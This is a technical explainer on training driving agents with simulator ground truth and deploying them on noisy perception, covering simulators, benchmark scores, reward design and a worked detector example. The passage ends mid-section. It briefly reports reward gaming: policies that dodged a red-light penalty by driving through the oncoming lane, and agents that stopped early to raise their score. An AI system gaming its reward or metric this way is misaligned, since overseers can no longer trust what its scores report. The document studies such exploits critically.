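# Training driving agents on simulator ground truth and deploying them on noisy perception

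## What a simulator knows and what a car can perceive

In self-driving research, a simulator is a program that moves virtual cars and pedestrians along virtual roads. Developers use simulators to train driving agents, the software that decides how a car steers, accelerates and brakes. An agent that learns by trial and error needs too much practice and crashes too often to be trained on public streets.

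A simulator stores the exact position of every object because it needs those positions to move the objects. A car on a real road has to estimate positions using cameras, often lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and detection software that turns their signals into a list of probable objects. Developers often train an agent on the simulator's exact positions and then deploy it on these estimates. Agents sometimes drive worse after this switch, and a good simulator score does not rule that out.

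### One pedestrian, described twice

A delivery van stands at the kerb. A pedestrian steps out from behind it, 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h.

The simulator stores each road user as a short row of numbers: position, heading, speed, the length and width of a box around it, and usually a label for its type. It also stores lanes and road edges as lines, and the colour of each traffic light. A pedestrian hidden behind a van still has a row, and that row is correct at every step of the simulation, commonly ten times a second.

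The car detects the pedestrian later and less reliably. Its sensors cannot pick up the pedestrian while the van blocks the view (occlusion). Once a head and a shoulder come into sight, the detection software may need several frames before it reports anything. At this speed, the car travels 7 metres in half a second. The reported position may also be wrong. To imitate the output of single-camera tracking software, *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shifted the true positions of vehicles by 0.5 metres on average and turned them by 5 degrees. An error of that size can put the pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the lane.

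The software can also assign the wrong class or miss the person. Some perception systems do not separate the classes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train agents for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They removed the class label from the agents' input because the car's software does not tell pedestrians from vehicles.

The simulator's exact record is the *true state*, which many papers call ground truth. The estimate that sensors and software produce during a drive is the *perceived state*.

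### How a policy learns

A driving *policy* is a function that takes an input at each moment, called the *observation*, and outputs driving actions or a planned path. In simulation, the developer chooses what the observation contains, which can be camera images or part of the simulator's true state.

*Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy a human or automatic driver. *Reinforcement learning* trains it by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as it can over time. The reward is a number assigned at each step, for example a small positive amount for reaching the next point on the route and a deduction for a collision. Since braking now may bring a benefit only seconds later, most methods also train a *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. Its estimates help determine whether an action turned out better than expected, and developers usually discard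 the critic after training. Most driving systems trained with reinforcement learning use PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that gathered the experience.

*Privileged information* is anything used in training that the deployed agent will lack. Even if a policy's only input is camera images, its training can rely heavily on privileged information, for example through a reward based on the exact distance to the pedestrian.

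### Three kinds of simulator

CARLA, an open-source simulator, uses a graphics engine to render hand-built streets from the viewpoints of the car's cameras, and it also simulates lidar and radar. For every image, it can supply the position of each road user, the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. Pairing images with this ground truth makes the simulator useful for training a camera policy. However, CARLA exposes objects only as bounding boxes, and Sisask and colleagues found that the boxes of light poles extend over the lane.

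Vectorised simulators represent the world as boxes and lines without rendering images, so they can give a driving agent only the true state. PufferDrive, which runs on road maps and traffic from Waymo's recordings, is one of the fastest. Sisask and colleagues describe its default observation as covering the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest road elements within 100 metres. PufferDrive selects these by distance, so the observation can include a nearby pedestrian who is hidden behind a van and whom a car's camera could not yet see.

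*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh et al., 2026) presents a richer simulator of the same type. It fills real street maps with parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers. The policy receives information on up to 20 other road users within 50 metres and up to 200 road segments. An optional setting, off by default, adds random errors to these inputs and deletes some of them.

nuPlan also hands its planners boxes and maps in place of images, but the traffic comes from 1,282 hours of real driving in four cities, and real traffic does not come with an exact record. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, had to make one. Their software went through each recording after the drive, with no time limit and with access to later frames, and produced what the field calls *auto-labels*. They inferred the traffic lights from the traffic. If vehicles were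 crossing an intersection in some direction, the light for that direction was green; if they slowed down or waited in front of it, red. They left out night drives and heavy rain, which would have lowered the quality of the labels. The "true state" of a nuPlan scene is therefore an estimate as well, a careful one made under favourable conditions. A pedestrian whom the labelling software missed exists neither for the planner nor for the score.

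Neural reconstructions are also built from recordings, but they produce camera images. HUGSIM uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small translucent ellipsoids to photographs so that the cloud looks right from new viewpoints too. AlpaSim, the simulator used in a 2026 challenge that NVIDIA co-organised, likewise renders new images as the car leaves the recorded path. The images come from an explicit scene, and *FlowSim* (2026) describes this type of rendering as a step from object boxes and the car's own position to pixels. Developers can treat those boxes as true state, with the same reservation as for nuPlan. Zhou and colleagues designed HUGSIM to work from noisy boxes predicted by detection software, and they smooth each vehicle's track with a model of how vehicles move. Buildings and fences have no boxes, so HUGSIM detects collisions with them by counting the ellipsoids inside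 the car's outline.

### Why developers train on the true state anyway

Speed is the most obvious reason to train on simulator ground truth instead of rendered images. On one server-grade graphics processor, Wu and colleagues measured 745,000 agent-steps per second for PufferDrive and 1.3 million for TerraZero, where an agent-step is one decision by one road user. They report that simulators that render images run at tens of frames per second. *Comfort by Construction* (2026), a study of how to keep learned driving comfortable, trained its PufferDrive policies for 2 billion steps, which would take about 45 minutes at the rate Wu and colleagues measured. A single camera-driven car at 30 frames per second would need a little over two years to complete the same number of steps.

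Reinforcement learning uses that much experience because a new policy acts more or less at random and has to happen to drive well before any reward can reinforce it. One of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained went through 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The other, a slower Transformer, went through 57 years' worth.

Learning to drive from images is also difficult because the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same whether the policy failed to see the pedestrian or failed to brake. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued that training directly from images mixes learning to see with learning to act, and they separated the two. Much of the field still uses the two-stage training that began with their method.

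In the first stage, an agent received a bird's-eye map straight from CARLA's internal state, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It imitated about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot, learning to predict waypoints, the next few points the car should pass through. The team shifted and rotated the map at random so the agent also practised getting back into its lane.

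In the second stage, this agent became the *teacher*. The *student* received one forward-facing camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and learned to predict waypoints close to the teacher's. Because the teacher is software, it can produce waypoints for any situation, including ones that no recording contains. The team therefore let the student drive, logged the situations it reached, and trained it on the teacher's waypoints for each one. This procedure, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), taught the student to recover from its own mistakes.

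The student was the first agent to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. That benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures, so the infraction rate is more informative. In most conditions, the student's rate was at most a tenth of the best earlier system's. Chen and colleagues tested the student only in CARLA, though they expected that existing methods could transfer it to a physical car.

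The method is still competitive in 2026. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and came third in the AlpaSim challenge. Their teacher uses the map to compute a path back to the route whenever the camera policy drifts off it. Leaving these corrections out of training removed most of the gain from practising in the simulator.

### How the benchmarks score a drive

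Six scores recur in this literature. Most of them multiply a few pass-or-fail factors by a weighted average of softer terms, so a collision can reduce the whole score to zero. "Time to collision" in the table is a safety margin. The agent fails it if it would hit something within a set time if it kept its current speed and direction.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| CARLA driving score (version 2.1) | route completion in per cent × 1 / (1 + sum of infraction coefficients) |
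| nuPlan closed-loop score | no at-fault collision × on the road × right direction × making progress × (5 time to collision + 5 progress + 4 speed limit + 2 comfort) / 16 |
| NAVSIM's PDMS | no at-fault collision × on the road × (5 progress + 5 time to collision + 2 comfort) / 12 |
| NAVSIM's EPDMS | no at-fault collision × on the road × right direction × traffic lights × (5 progress + 5 time to collision + 2 lane keeping + 2 + 2 for two comfort terms) / 16 |
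| HUGSIM's HD-Score | route completion × average over the drive of [no collision × on the road × (5 time to collision + 2 comfort) / 7] |
| AlpaSim scene score | 0 after an at-fault collision, leaving the road or leaving the route corridor; otherwise progress / 0.8, at most 1 |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets penalty coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign, with further penalties for blocking scenarios and for driving too slowly. An agent that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, while one that runs a single red light instead scores 71. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied one factor per infraction, which let some agents score higher by stopping early to avoid further infractions. CARLA changed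 the formula for this reason, so a driving score means little without the leaderboard version.

The nuPlan score comes from *closed-loop* simulation, in which the agent's actions determine what it sees next. Other traffic either moves as it did in the recording or reacts according to a simple car-following rule, and papers report the two modes separately.

To compute PDMS, *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the policy real sensor data only once and has it commit to a four-second path. A program then simulates driving that path among the annotated boxes while everyone else moves as recorded. EPDMS comes from NAVSIM's second version, which adds a second stage described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). This stage scores the policy on extra views, rendered in advance around the place where the human driver was four seconds later, and gives most weight to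 the views nearest to where the policy's first plan ended. EPDMS multiplies the scores from the two stages. Across 83 planners, the combined score tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than a single stage did (R² of 0.8 against 0.7). Those planners all took the labelled objects and the map as input, so the agreement was never tested for planners that use camera images, which the benchmark is meant to evaluate.

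*MORE* (2026) lists the weights used in HD-Score. According to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), the metric's public code scores the path the policy planned at each moment, not the path the car then drove. *DriveWLA* (2026) reports results from a corrected evaluator, so this is another score that needs to be reported with its evaluator version. In AlpaSim, a car leaves the route corridor when it strays 4 metres or more to the side, and progress is measured relative to the recorded drive. The official leaderboard ranks entries by a statistical estimate of ability rather than the plain average of scene scores.

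All of these scores depend on the true state or on annotations. That is acceptable, because a scorer may use information that the driving policy lacks. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from one of the AlpaSim challenge's organisers, shows a policy that drives on cameras, with maps used only to calculate the metrics. But errors in the reference data do affect the scores. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists a fault, since repaired, that caused some scenes to register violations even when the car followed the recorded path. NAVSIM drops scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8, partly to remove bad labels, and EPDMS does not penalise violations that the human driver also committed.

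These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the policy received as input. TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan with a policy that reads labelled boxes, so its score doesn't measure perception. CARLA's leaderboard bans the simulator's ground truth, but researchers also run CARLA's routes outside the leaderboard with privileged input. Sisask and colleagues did this with two networks, which scored about 30 on one set of routes where Gigaflow, an earlier agent with the same kind of input, had scored 93.

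Even among camera policies, PDMS and AlpaSim can give opposite rankings. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the planner DrivoR reached a PDMS of 93.7 and an AlpaSim average of 0.349, while their own policy reached 88.5 and 0.907. Only their policy had trained in AlpaSim, which explains part of the gap there. On HUGSIM, where neither had trained, their policy still led by 0.460 to 0.322.

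## Listing every training signal that uses the true state

Anyone who deploys a driving policy, or judges a claim about it, needs a list of where training used exact positions, maps or signals, and what the car will have instead of each. The seven places to check are the policy's input, the navigation goal, the reward, the critic, a teacher's labels, the rules that end an episode, and the final score.

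Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) describes two systems that together use all seven. DriveRL, a policy that takes boxes and maps as input, learns by reinforcement learning in scenes from nuPlan's recordings. DriveZero, a camera-only student, learns from the paths DriveRL drives.

### What disappears at deployment

The policy needs an input at every step, so its true-state input cannot just be dropped at deployment. DriveRL receives data on up to 95 other road users within 200 metres, including each one's motion over the last 0.8 seconds, and on up to 256 pieces of the map, including the colour of the traffic lights that govern them. When Xiaomi put DriveRL on a small fleet of cars, object detection software supplied the road user data, and online mapping software, which works out the lanes during the drive, supplied the map. The alternative is to replace the whole policy with a student such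 as DriveZero, which takes four camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command.

The navigation goal also belongs on this list, though it is easy to overlook. In training, DriveRL receives one or two points based on where the recorded car later went, and they stay fixed for the whole episode. A car on the road has no recorded future, so it receives two points on its planned route, recomputed at every step. The farther point is 12 seconds ahead at the current speed and the nearer one is half that distance, or about 167 and 83 metres at 50 km/h. When Xiaomi EV gave the trained policy only the farther point, its scores fell by 0.8 to 2.2 on all six nuPlan tests. A recorded goal can also reveal something about the traffic, since a human driver who had to wait did not get as far.

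After training, the reward is normally dropped and not replaced, because the policy doesn't need it to choose an action. DriveRL has an optional search that uses the reward while driving. Before each action, the software samples up to 64 candidate actions from the policy and simulates each one for five steps, using a simple motion model for the other road users. It scores each candidate by adding the training reward over those steps to the critic's estimate of the reward after them. It replaces the policy's usual action only if another candidate scores better by a set margin. This search raised the average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57. On a car, the search would have to compute the reward from the perceived state, so a pedestrian the detector missed would not lower any candidate's score.

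Without such a search, developers can discard the critic. Privileged information can enter a critic through its inputs or through the rewards it learns to predict. DriveRL's critic takes the same kind of observation as the policy, so privileged information can enter it only through the rewards.

A teacher's labels also disappear after training, but what the student learned from them stays in its network. To produce a label, DriveRL drives four seconds forward from a recorded moment while everyone else moves as in the recording. The resulting path therefore includes reactions to events that happened after the student's camera images were taken. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van two seconds into the run, DriveRL slows down for them, and the label includes that slowdown. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) produces labels in much the same way with a teacher trained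 in PufferDrive, but starts each run from wherever the camera student has driven to in AlpaSim.

These two teachers have different rules for ending an episode. DriveRL's rollout stops when the car leaves the road, so the policy loses any reward it could still have received. OPTED's teacher keeps driving after an infraction and can receive repeated penalties, which gives it practice in recovering. Both rules require exact road edges and are needed only in training. On a test drive, the nearest equivalent is a safety driver taking over.

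DriveZero uses its final evaluation score, PDMS, as a training signal. The network proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of it learns to predict from the images how NAVSIM's scoring program would rate each path on the components of PDMS. In the car, the network uses these predictions to choose a path. A high PDMS for DriveZero therefore partly measures how well the network has learned to predict PDMS.

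### DriveRL's reward, term by term

At each step, DriveRL's policy receives the reward

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (1/H) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆)

Here h is the penalty for a serious event, g is a bonus for reaching the goal, each q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and d is 1 if the step ends the rollout and 0 otherwise. H is the rollout length, 110 steps, or 22 seconds at five steps per second. In the main text of *DriveZero*, every serious event ends the rollout, but the appendix mentions this only for leaving the road.

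A flawless step earns 1/110 from the quality scores, so a flawless rollout earns 1. The penalty for one collision is also 1. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a high score cannot offset a low one. Two scores of 0.5 cut the step's quality reward to a quarter, and a single zero removes it. None of the six scores measures progress, so only the goal bonus rewards it.

| Term | True state it needs | What a car would have to use |
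|---|---|---|
| Collision (h): −1 for each new one | position, heading, length and width of every road user | boxes from detection software |
| Leaving the road (h): −2, adjusted for speed | road edges; the car's own position and speed | a stored map and an estimate of the car's place on it, or detected road edges |
| Goal (g): 0.5, once, within 1.5 metres | the car's position; a point from the recorded future | estimated position; a point on the planned route |
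| Crossing lanes (q) | lane lines and the car's outline | detected lane markings |
| Lane centre (q) | centre line of the lane | a line inferred from the markings or taken from a map |
| Kerb (q) | position of the kerb | a camera or lidar estimate |
| Comfort (q) | the car's own acceleration and its changes | the car's motion sensors |
| Time to collision (q) | position, heading, speed and size of other road users | boxes tracked over several frames, to estimate speed |
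| Speeding (q) | the car's speed and the lane's speed limit | the speedometer, and a map or sign-reading software |

Comfort depends least on the simulator, since a car can measure its own acceleration directly. Collision and time to collision depend on it most. For the pedestrian 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. A position error of half a metre along the road changes that by 0.04 seconds. The same error sideways can put the pedestrian outside the car's path, in which case the calculation returns no collision.

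Even careful labels can produce false collisions. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined all 15 collisions that their policy Gigaflow had in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They traced nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, with road users appearing inside the car's outline. A reward based on box overlap would have penalized the policy for all nine.

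Traffic lights are missing from the table because DriveRL's reward has no term for them. The policy does receive their state as input, with each piece of the map marked red, yellow, green or unknown. In a smaller training run, adding this input raised all six nuPlan scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Xiaomi EV then tried a reward for obeying the lights. The rate of red-light violations, counted only in scenes where the human driver had complied, fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan's score does not penalise running a red light, so a developer who tuned the reward to the benchmark would leave this term out.

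The critic splits its estimate into eight parts, one for the serious events, one for the goal and one for each quality score. This lets a developer see which term matters in the critic's estimate for a given situation. The parts add up to the same total, so the split does not change what the policy is trained to do.

### How other rewards treat collisions, lanes and progress

Four other systems show how much the choice of terms can vary. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train *PerlAD* on recorded data to plan from camera images. A program then moves boxes along the planned path and computes the reward without rendering anything. OPTED's teacher and Gigaflow read the true state in vectorised simulators. Gigaflow learns by *self-play*, meaning that copies of the same policy control all the traffic. In NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* framework, a camera policy drives in AlpaSim and receives its reward after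 the drive ends. The framework's default algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts with one another and so needs no critic.

PerlAD's collision penalty is −50 for a pedestrian, −30 for a vehicle and −10 for a traffic cone, so it requires each object's type as well as its box. The boxes follow paths that PerlAD's own network predicts from the images and the car's plan, rather than the recorded paths. If the network wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, a plan that would hit the pedestrian receives no penalty. PerlAD's reward is therefore both less privileged and less reliable than the others.

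The example reward in a guide by NVIDIA (2026) gives 1 for progress, −10 for any collision and −5 for leaving the road. If a policy can either stand still or complete the drive at some risk of a collision, then, ignoring the smaller terms, driving has the higher expected reward as long as that risk is below one in ten. That tolerates too much risk for a road car, though NVIDIA offers the reward as a starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see.

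Gigaflow's reward adds up nine terms, covering goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and elapsed time. Instead of fixing the weights on these terms, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw them at random for every agent at the start of each episode and include them in the agent's input. One network learns both cautious and aggressive driving, and a developer can choose between them later by setting the weights. The car doesn't have to sense the weights, so using them as inputs causes no problems at deployment.

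A simulator's exactness can cause trouble. Gigaflow's training steps last 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres, far enough to pass through a pedestrian between two steps. The simulator therefore traces the path of each corner of a box and checks whether it crosses another box. The team had to loosen the check for road edges because its maps contained gaps between lanes, some under a millimetre wide, and the simulator counted driving over them as leaving the road. The road-edge check now has a tolerance of 15 centimetres during training.

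Lanes get very different treatment. PerlAD deducts 30 for crossing a double solid line and 10 for a single one. Gigaflow rewards driving near the centre of the lane and in its direction. NVIDIA's example has no lane term. OPTED's teacher has no lane penalty either, but its progress only counts while it is close to a lane's centre line and roughly parallel to it:

r = lane × new progress + w₁ × goal − w₂ × collision − w₃ × off road

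In this formula, "lane", "goal", "collision" and "off road" are each 1 or 0, and the w's are fixed weights. "New progress" is the share of the route that the car has covered for the first time. It adds up to at most 1, however fast the car drives. Da Col and colleagues added this term because PufferDrive's standard reward came only when the car reached the goal, which favoured fast driving.

A policy can also exploit gaps in a rule based on exact geometry. Gigaflow's red-light term penalises crossing a stop line while the light is red. Sisask and colleagues trained networks that learned to avoid a red-light penalty by driving through the junction in the oncoming lane. The team suggests adding a penalty for being in the junction on red.

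Adding more reward terms does not by itself produce a policy that copes with unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a study of how driving policies generalise, compared a reward with goal, collision and off-road terms to one that also covered comfort and lane alignment. After up to 100 billion agent-steps of self-play, both kinds of policy rarely collided with copies of themselves, but neither avoided collisions as well in traffic that followed a simple car-following rule.

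Most of these systems also use the recorded future, which a car on the road never has. PerlAD subtracts the distance between the simulated drive and the recorded one from its reward. Gao, Zhang and colleagues included this term to cover behaviour they had written no rule for, such as slowing down at stop signs. NVIDIA's example subtracts the same distance with a weight of 0.01. OPTED's teacher is given the path the human drove as its route. Only Gigaflow uses no recordings, and it places its goals at random on the map.

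### Which policies train on incomplete input

A hidden pedestrian does not appear in a camera image, so PerlAD and AlpaGym's policy train with occlusion and limited range without any extra work. Policies that read boxes train with these limits only if a developer programs them in.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not model occlusion explicitly. They give each agent only the 20 nearest of up to 150 road users, within 200 metres, and consider this enough to prepare it for limited observation. This is a weak substitute, because a pedestrian behind a van 25 metres ahead will usually be among the nearest 20, and the policy then receives their exact position. The simulator comes closer to real faults when it adds noise to the agent's own state, leaves out about half of the map points at random and removes many of the traffic lights. Up to 5% of agents sometimes receive no information about other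 vehicles, but the team excludes these agents' experience from training. The policy therefore learns to share the road with inattentive drivers but gets no practice in driving with missing detections itself.

The team reports that Gigaflow still coped with nuPlan's flawed traffic lights and with obstacles that appeared at the last moment. That is encouraging, but nuPlan's auto-labels are probably cleaner than what a car perceives as it drives.

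DriveRL trains on the same kind of labels, and its simulator leaves out some road users who enter the recording late. They appear only if the policy's car is then within 5 metres of the human driver's recorded position and points in nearly the same direction. This check prevents a vehicle from appearing on top of a car that has driven differently from the human. But a policy that drives 1 metre per second faster than the human will be out of range after five seconds, and no new road users will appear from then on.

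Training under imperfect conditions may also lower scores on a clean benchmark. Xiaomi EV trained a self-play version of DriveRL with parts of the motion history deleted, noise added to the car's dynamics, and sudden braking by vehicles ahead. It averaged 92.29 on nuPlan, compared with 93.11 without the three changes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing history. For its test cars, Xiaomi mixed recorded outputs of the cars' own perception software into the training input.

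OPTED's teacher receives exact positions and speeds. Sisask and colleagues also assume perfect observation, and call this a more fundamental limitation than their reward or network size. They conclude that a policy for their car in Tartu must train with occlusion and detection noise.

The table compares the five systems by entry point. Bench2Drive is a set of test routes in CARLA, and Waymax is a simulator for Waymo's recordings.

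| Entry point | DriveRL | PerlAD | OPTED's teacher | Gigaflow | AlpaGym example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy input | labelled boxes, map, lights | camera images | exact boxes and map | exact boxes, map, lights | camera images, own motion, route |
| Hidden pedestrian in the input? | yes, if labelled | no | yes, if near enough | yes, if among the nearest 20 | no |
| Basis of the reward | boxes, lanes, road edges, speed limits | predicted paths of others, recorded map | boxes, lanes, road edges | boxes, lanes, road edges, red lights | collisions and road edges in AlpaSim |
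| Use of the recorded future | goal points | distance to recorded drive | route and goal points | none | distance to recorded drive |
| Driving labels | none; supplies them to DriveZero | recorded paths, for steering | none; supplies them to camera students | none | none at this stage |
| End of an episode | after 22 seconds or on leaving the road | end of the simulated plan | penalties do not end it | cut-off, with the critic estimating the rest | set number of steps |
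| Score | nuPlan | Bench2Drive | AlpaSim, through its students | CARLA, nuPlan, Waymax | AlpaSim |

### True state in the reward or in the input

The first and third rows of the table are best read separately. If a policy training in AlpaGym hits the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, it loses 10 points, even though its cameras showed only a van until the last moment. The penalty may teach it to slow down near vans, or may only make training noisier. Either way, the policy has learned to act on camera images, which it will also receive on the road.

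A policy that receives the pedestrian's box as input can earn more reward in the same scene by braking for this pedestrian and passing every other van at full speed. Training therefore gives it no incentive to be cautious around vans. On the road, the box arrives only after the pedestrian comes into view and the detector responds. Until then, the policy keeps going, as it learned to do when there is no box.

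A developer who finds the true state in a reward should ask whether the policy could have earned that reward with the information it had. If the true state is in the input, the developer needs to know which software will supply it in the car, and with what delay and errors. DriveZero's own input doesn't include the true state, but it learned from paths produced by DriveRL, which had the ground-truth boxes.

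## Deciding whether reward and critic may use the true state

A reward may use the true state even if the policy never does, and it usually should. A penalty based on exact positions counts every collision, including those with pedestrians the detector missed. A critic may also use the true state, provided it receives the policy's input as well. On the road, software that computes a reward or consults a critic has only the perceived state.

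### How a policy learns from a reward it could not compute

The standard mathematical model of an agent with incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). At each step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and earns a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, but never s itself, and it chooses each action from its *history* h, the sequence of observations and actions so far. It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

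Several states can fit one history. If the camera has recorded nothing but a parked van, someone may or may not be standing behind it. Let P(s | h) be the probability of state s after history h. Action a then earns, on average,

R(h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h) R(s, a)

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe this average as the reward function of the problem from the agent's perspective. A policy that receives only h can do no better than to maximise it together with the later rewards that the action makes possible. Nobody has to calculate the probabilities, because the simulator returns R(s, a) for the true state, and over many encounters with the same history these rewards average out to R(h, a). If someone steps out from behind one van in fifty, driving past vans at full speed reduces the average reward by about a fiftieth of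 the collision penalty per van, which may be enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

This works only if the policy trains on observations like those it will have on the road. If its input is exact boxes, the sum has only one term, and the policy has no uncertainty to be careful about.

### A detector that misses one pedestrian in five

Suppose a car approaches a spot where a pedestrian may step into the road. The penalty is 1 for slowing down and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. A pedestrian is there in 10% of encounters. The detector reports 80% of these pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. For simplicity, assume that slowing down always prevents a collision and that driving on always causes one when a pedestrian is there.

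A policy trained on the true state learns to slow down exactly when a pedestrian is there, and its average penalty in training is 0.1 per encounter. When the developer connects it to the detector, it slows down whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. Slowing for real pedestrians then contributes 0.08 to the average penalty, and slowing for false alarms contributes 0.018. The detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of all encounters, and each miss has a penalty of 100, which adds 2. The total is 2.098, about 21 times the penalty in training.

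The table compares this policy with two simpler ones. The last column shows what the reward would be if it were computed from the detector's boxes instead of the true state.

| Policy on the road | True cost per encounter | Cost computed from detections |
|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 10 | 9.8 |
| Slow down when the detector reports someone | 2.098 | 0.098 |
| Always slow down | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With this detector, the best policy is to slow down every time. When the detector reports nobody, a pedestrian is still there in 2.2% of cases. Driving on therefore incurs an average penalty of 2.2, compared with 1 for slowing down. A policy trained on the detector's output and penalized for every real collision would learn to slow down every time.

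The best policy has a cost of 1.0 with this detector and 0.1 with perfect information. The detector therefore accounts for 0.9 of the total rise of 1.998. The other 1.098 comes from training on the wrong input, and the developer can remove it without improving the detector.

A reward computed from detections would hide the problem because it contains no penalty for hitting a pedestrian the detector missed. Under this reward, the risky policy has a cost of 0.098 and ranks far ahead of the safe one. Training on it would make the car act as if its detections were always correct, however bad the detector was.

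The best policy depends on how good the detector is. Slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 100. After a report of "nobody", the probability stays above that level unless the detector finds more than about 91% of pedestrians. With a detector that finds 95%, slowing down only when it reports a pedestrian is the better policy, with an average penalty of 0.613. A developer who simulates a 95% detector but installs an 80% detector will get the risky policy again, even though every penalty in training was correct.

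Always slowing down is also crude, but the policy has no better option in the example because its only input is the detector's report. Suppose it can also tell whether a van is parked at the kerb. A van is present in a fifth of the empty scenes, and every pedestrian the detector missed was behind one. If the policy slows down whenever the detector reports a pedestrian or a van is present, it hits nobody and incurs a penalty of 0.294 per encounter. To learn this, the policy has to perceive the van, and the reward has to take into account the pedestrian the detector missed.

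### Collisions nobody could foresee

The averaging takes many encounters. When the detector reports nobody and the car drives on, the penalty is zero about 978 times in a thousand and 100 the other 22 times. The average penalty is 2.2, with a standard deviation of almost 15, so it takes roughly 600 such encounters before the sample average is two standard errors above the penalty for slowing down. A vectorised simulator gets through that number quickly, but one that renders images takes longer, and rarer events need far more encounters.

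Some penalties should not change the policy. If a collision carries a penalty of 100 and a pedestrian runs into the road without warning in one encounter out of 10,000, the expected penalty for driving on is 0.01, and slowing down every time would lose more reward than it saves. Each of these collisions still pushes the policy away from the actions it took. These pushes cancel out in the long run, but until then they add noise to training.

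If the developer deletes penalties for unforeseeable events from the reward, "unforeseeable" has to mean that the policy's history made the event no more likely than usual. Deleting the penalty for every collision with a pedestrian who was out of view would also remove the penalties that teach the policy caution around vans, which can hide pedestrians.

Continuing training on real drives is harder because the true state isn't available there. Auto-labels can partly replace it, since they can include pedestrians whom the car's own detector reported too late. A pedestrian whom both the auto-labels and the detector miss adds no penalty to the reward, as in the last column of the table.

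### An exact reward can still ask for the wrong thing

The belief argument assumes that R(s, a) expresses what the developer wants. Simulators make it easy to write detailed rewards from exact lane positions and distances, but a policy can learn to satisfy those details without learning to drive well on other roads. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) looked for a way to keep the fast learning from such rewards without the side effects. Their teacher and student have the same observations, and only the teacher's reward is privileged.

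Both agents use a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the situation will develop, so that the policy can practise on predicted sequences, each 15 steps long in this case. For lane following, the teacher's reward combined the distance from the lane centre, the heading error, a target speed of about 20 km/h, progress, and penalties for stalling, crossing lane markings and collisions, with a bonus of 200 at the goal. The student received a reward of 1 when it came within 2 metres of the goal without a collision, and 0 at every other step.

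Khanzada and Kwon froze the teacher's world model and ran it alongside the student's on the images the student collected. An extra training term pulled the student's internal description of each scene, and its prediction of the next one, towards the teacher's. The student then learned its policy from scratch with its own sparse reward, without copying the teacher's actions or estimates of future reward.

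The two test tasks in CARLA were following a lane on rural roads without traffic and overtaking a single scripted car. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, averaged over three training runs. "Hindsight replay", a standard aid for sparse rewards, relabels a failed attempt as if the place the car reached had been its goal.

| Agent | Lane, training routes | Lane, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
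|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, detailed reward | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward alone | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sparse reward, hindsight replay | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Student with teacher's world model | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

The lane-following result is more useful than the overtaking result. The student beat its teacher by 23 percentage points on the training routes and by 9 on new ones. It led hindsight replay by only 4 points on new routes, although hindsight replay crossed lane markings more than twice as often. Neither agent learned to overtake on new routes. Khanzada and Kwon report a 27-fold improvement there, but only from 0.2% to 6.2%, and the student still had about 27 collisions per kilometre.

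The experiment provides evidence about overly detailed rewards but does not test perception errors, because both agents observed an image in which the simulator had coloured each pixel according to its true class. The image came from a virtual camera 20 metres above the car. No car has such a view, which would show a pedestrian behind a van as clearly as one in front of it. A developer would have to replace this input before the student could drive on a road.

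### What goes wrong if the critic receives only the state

After each action, the training algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

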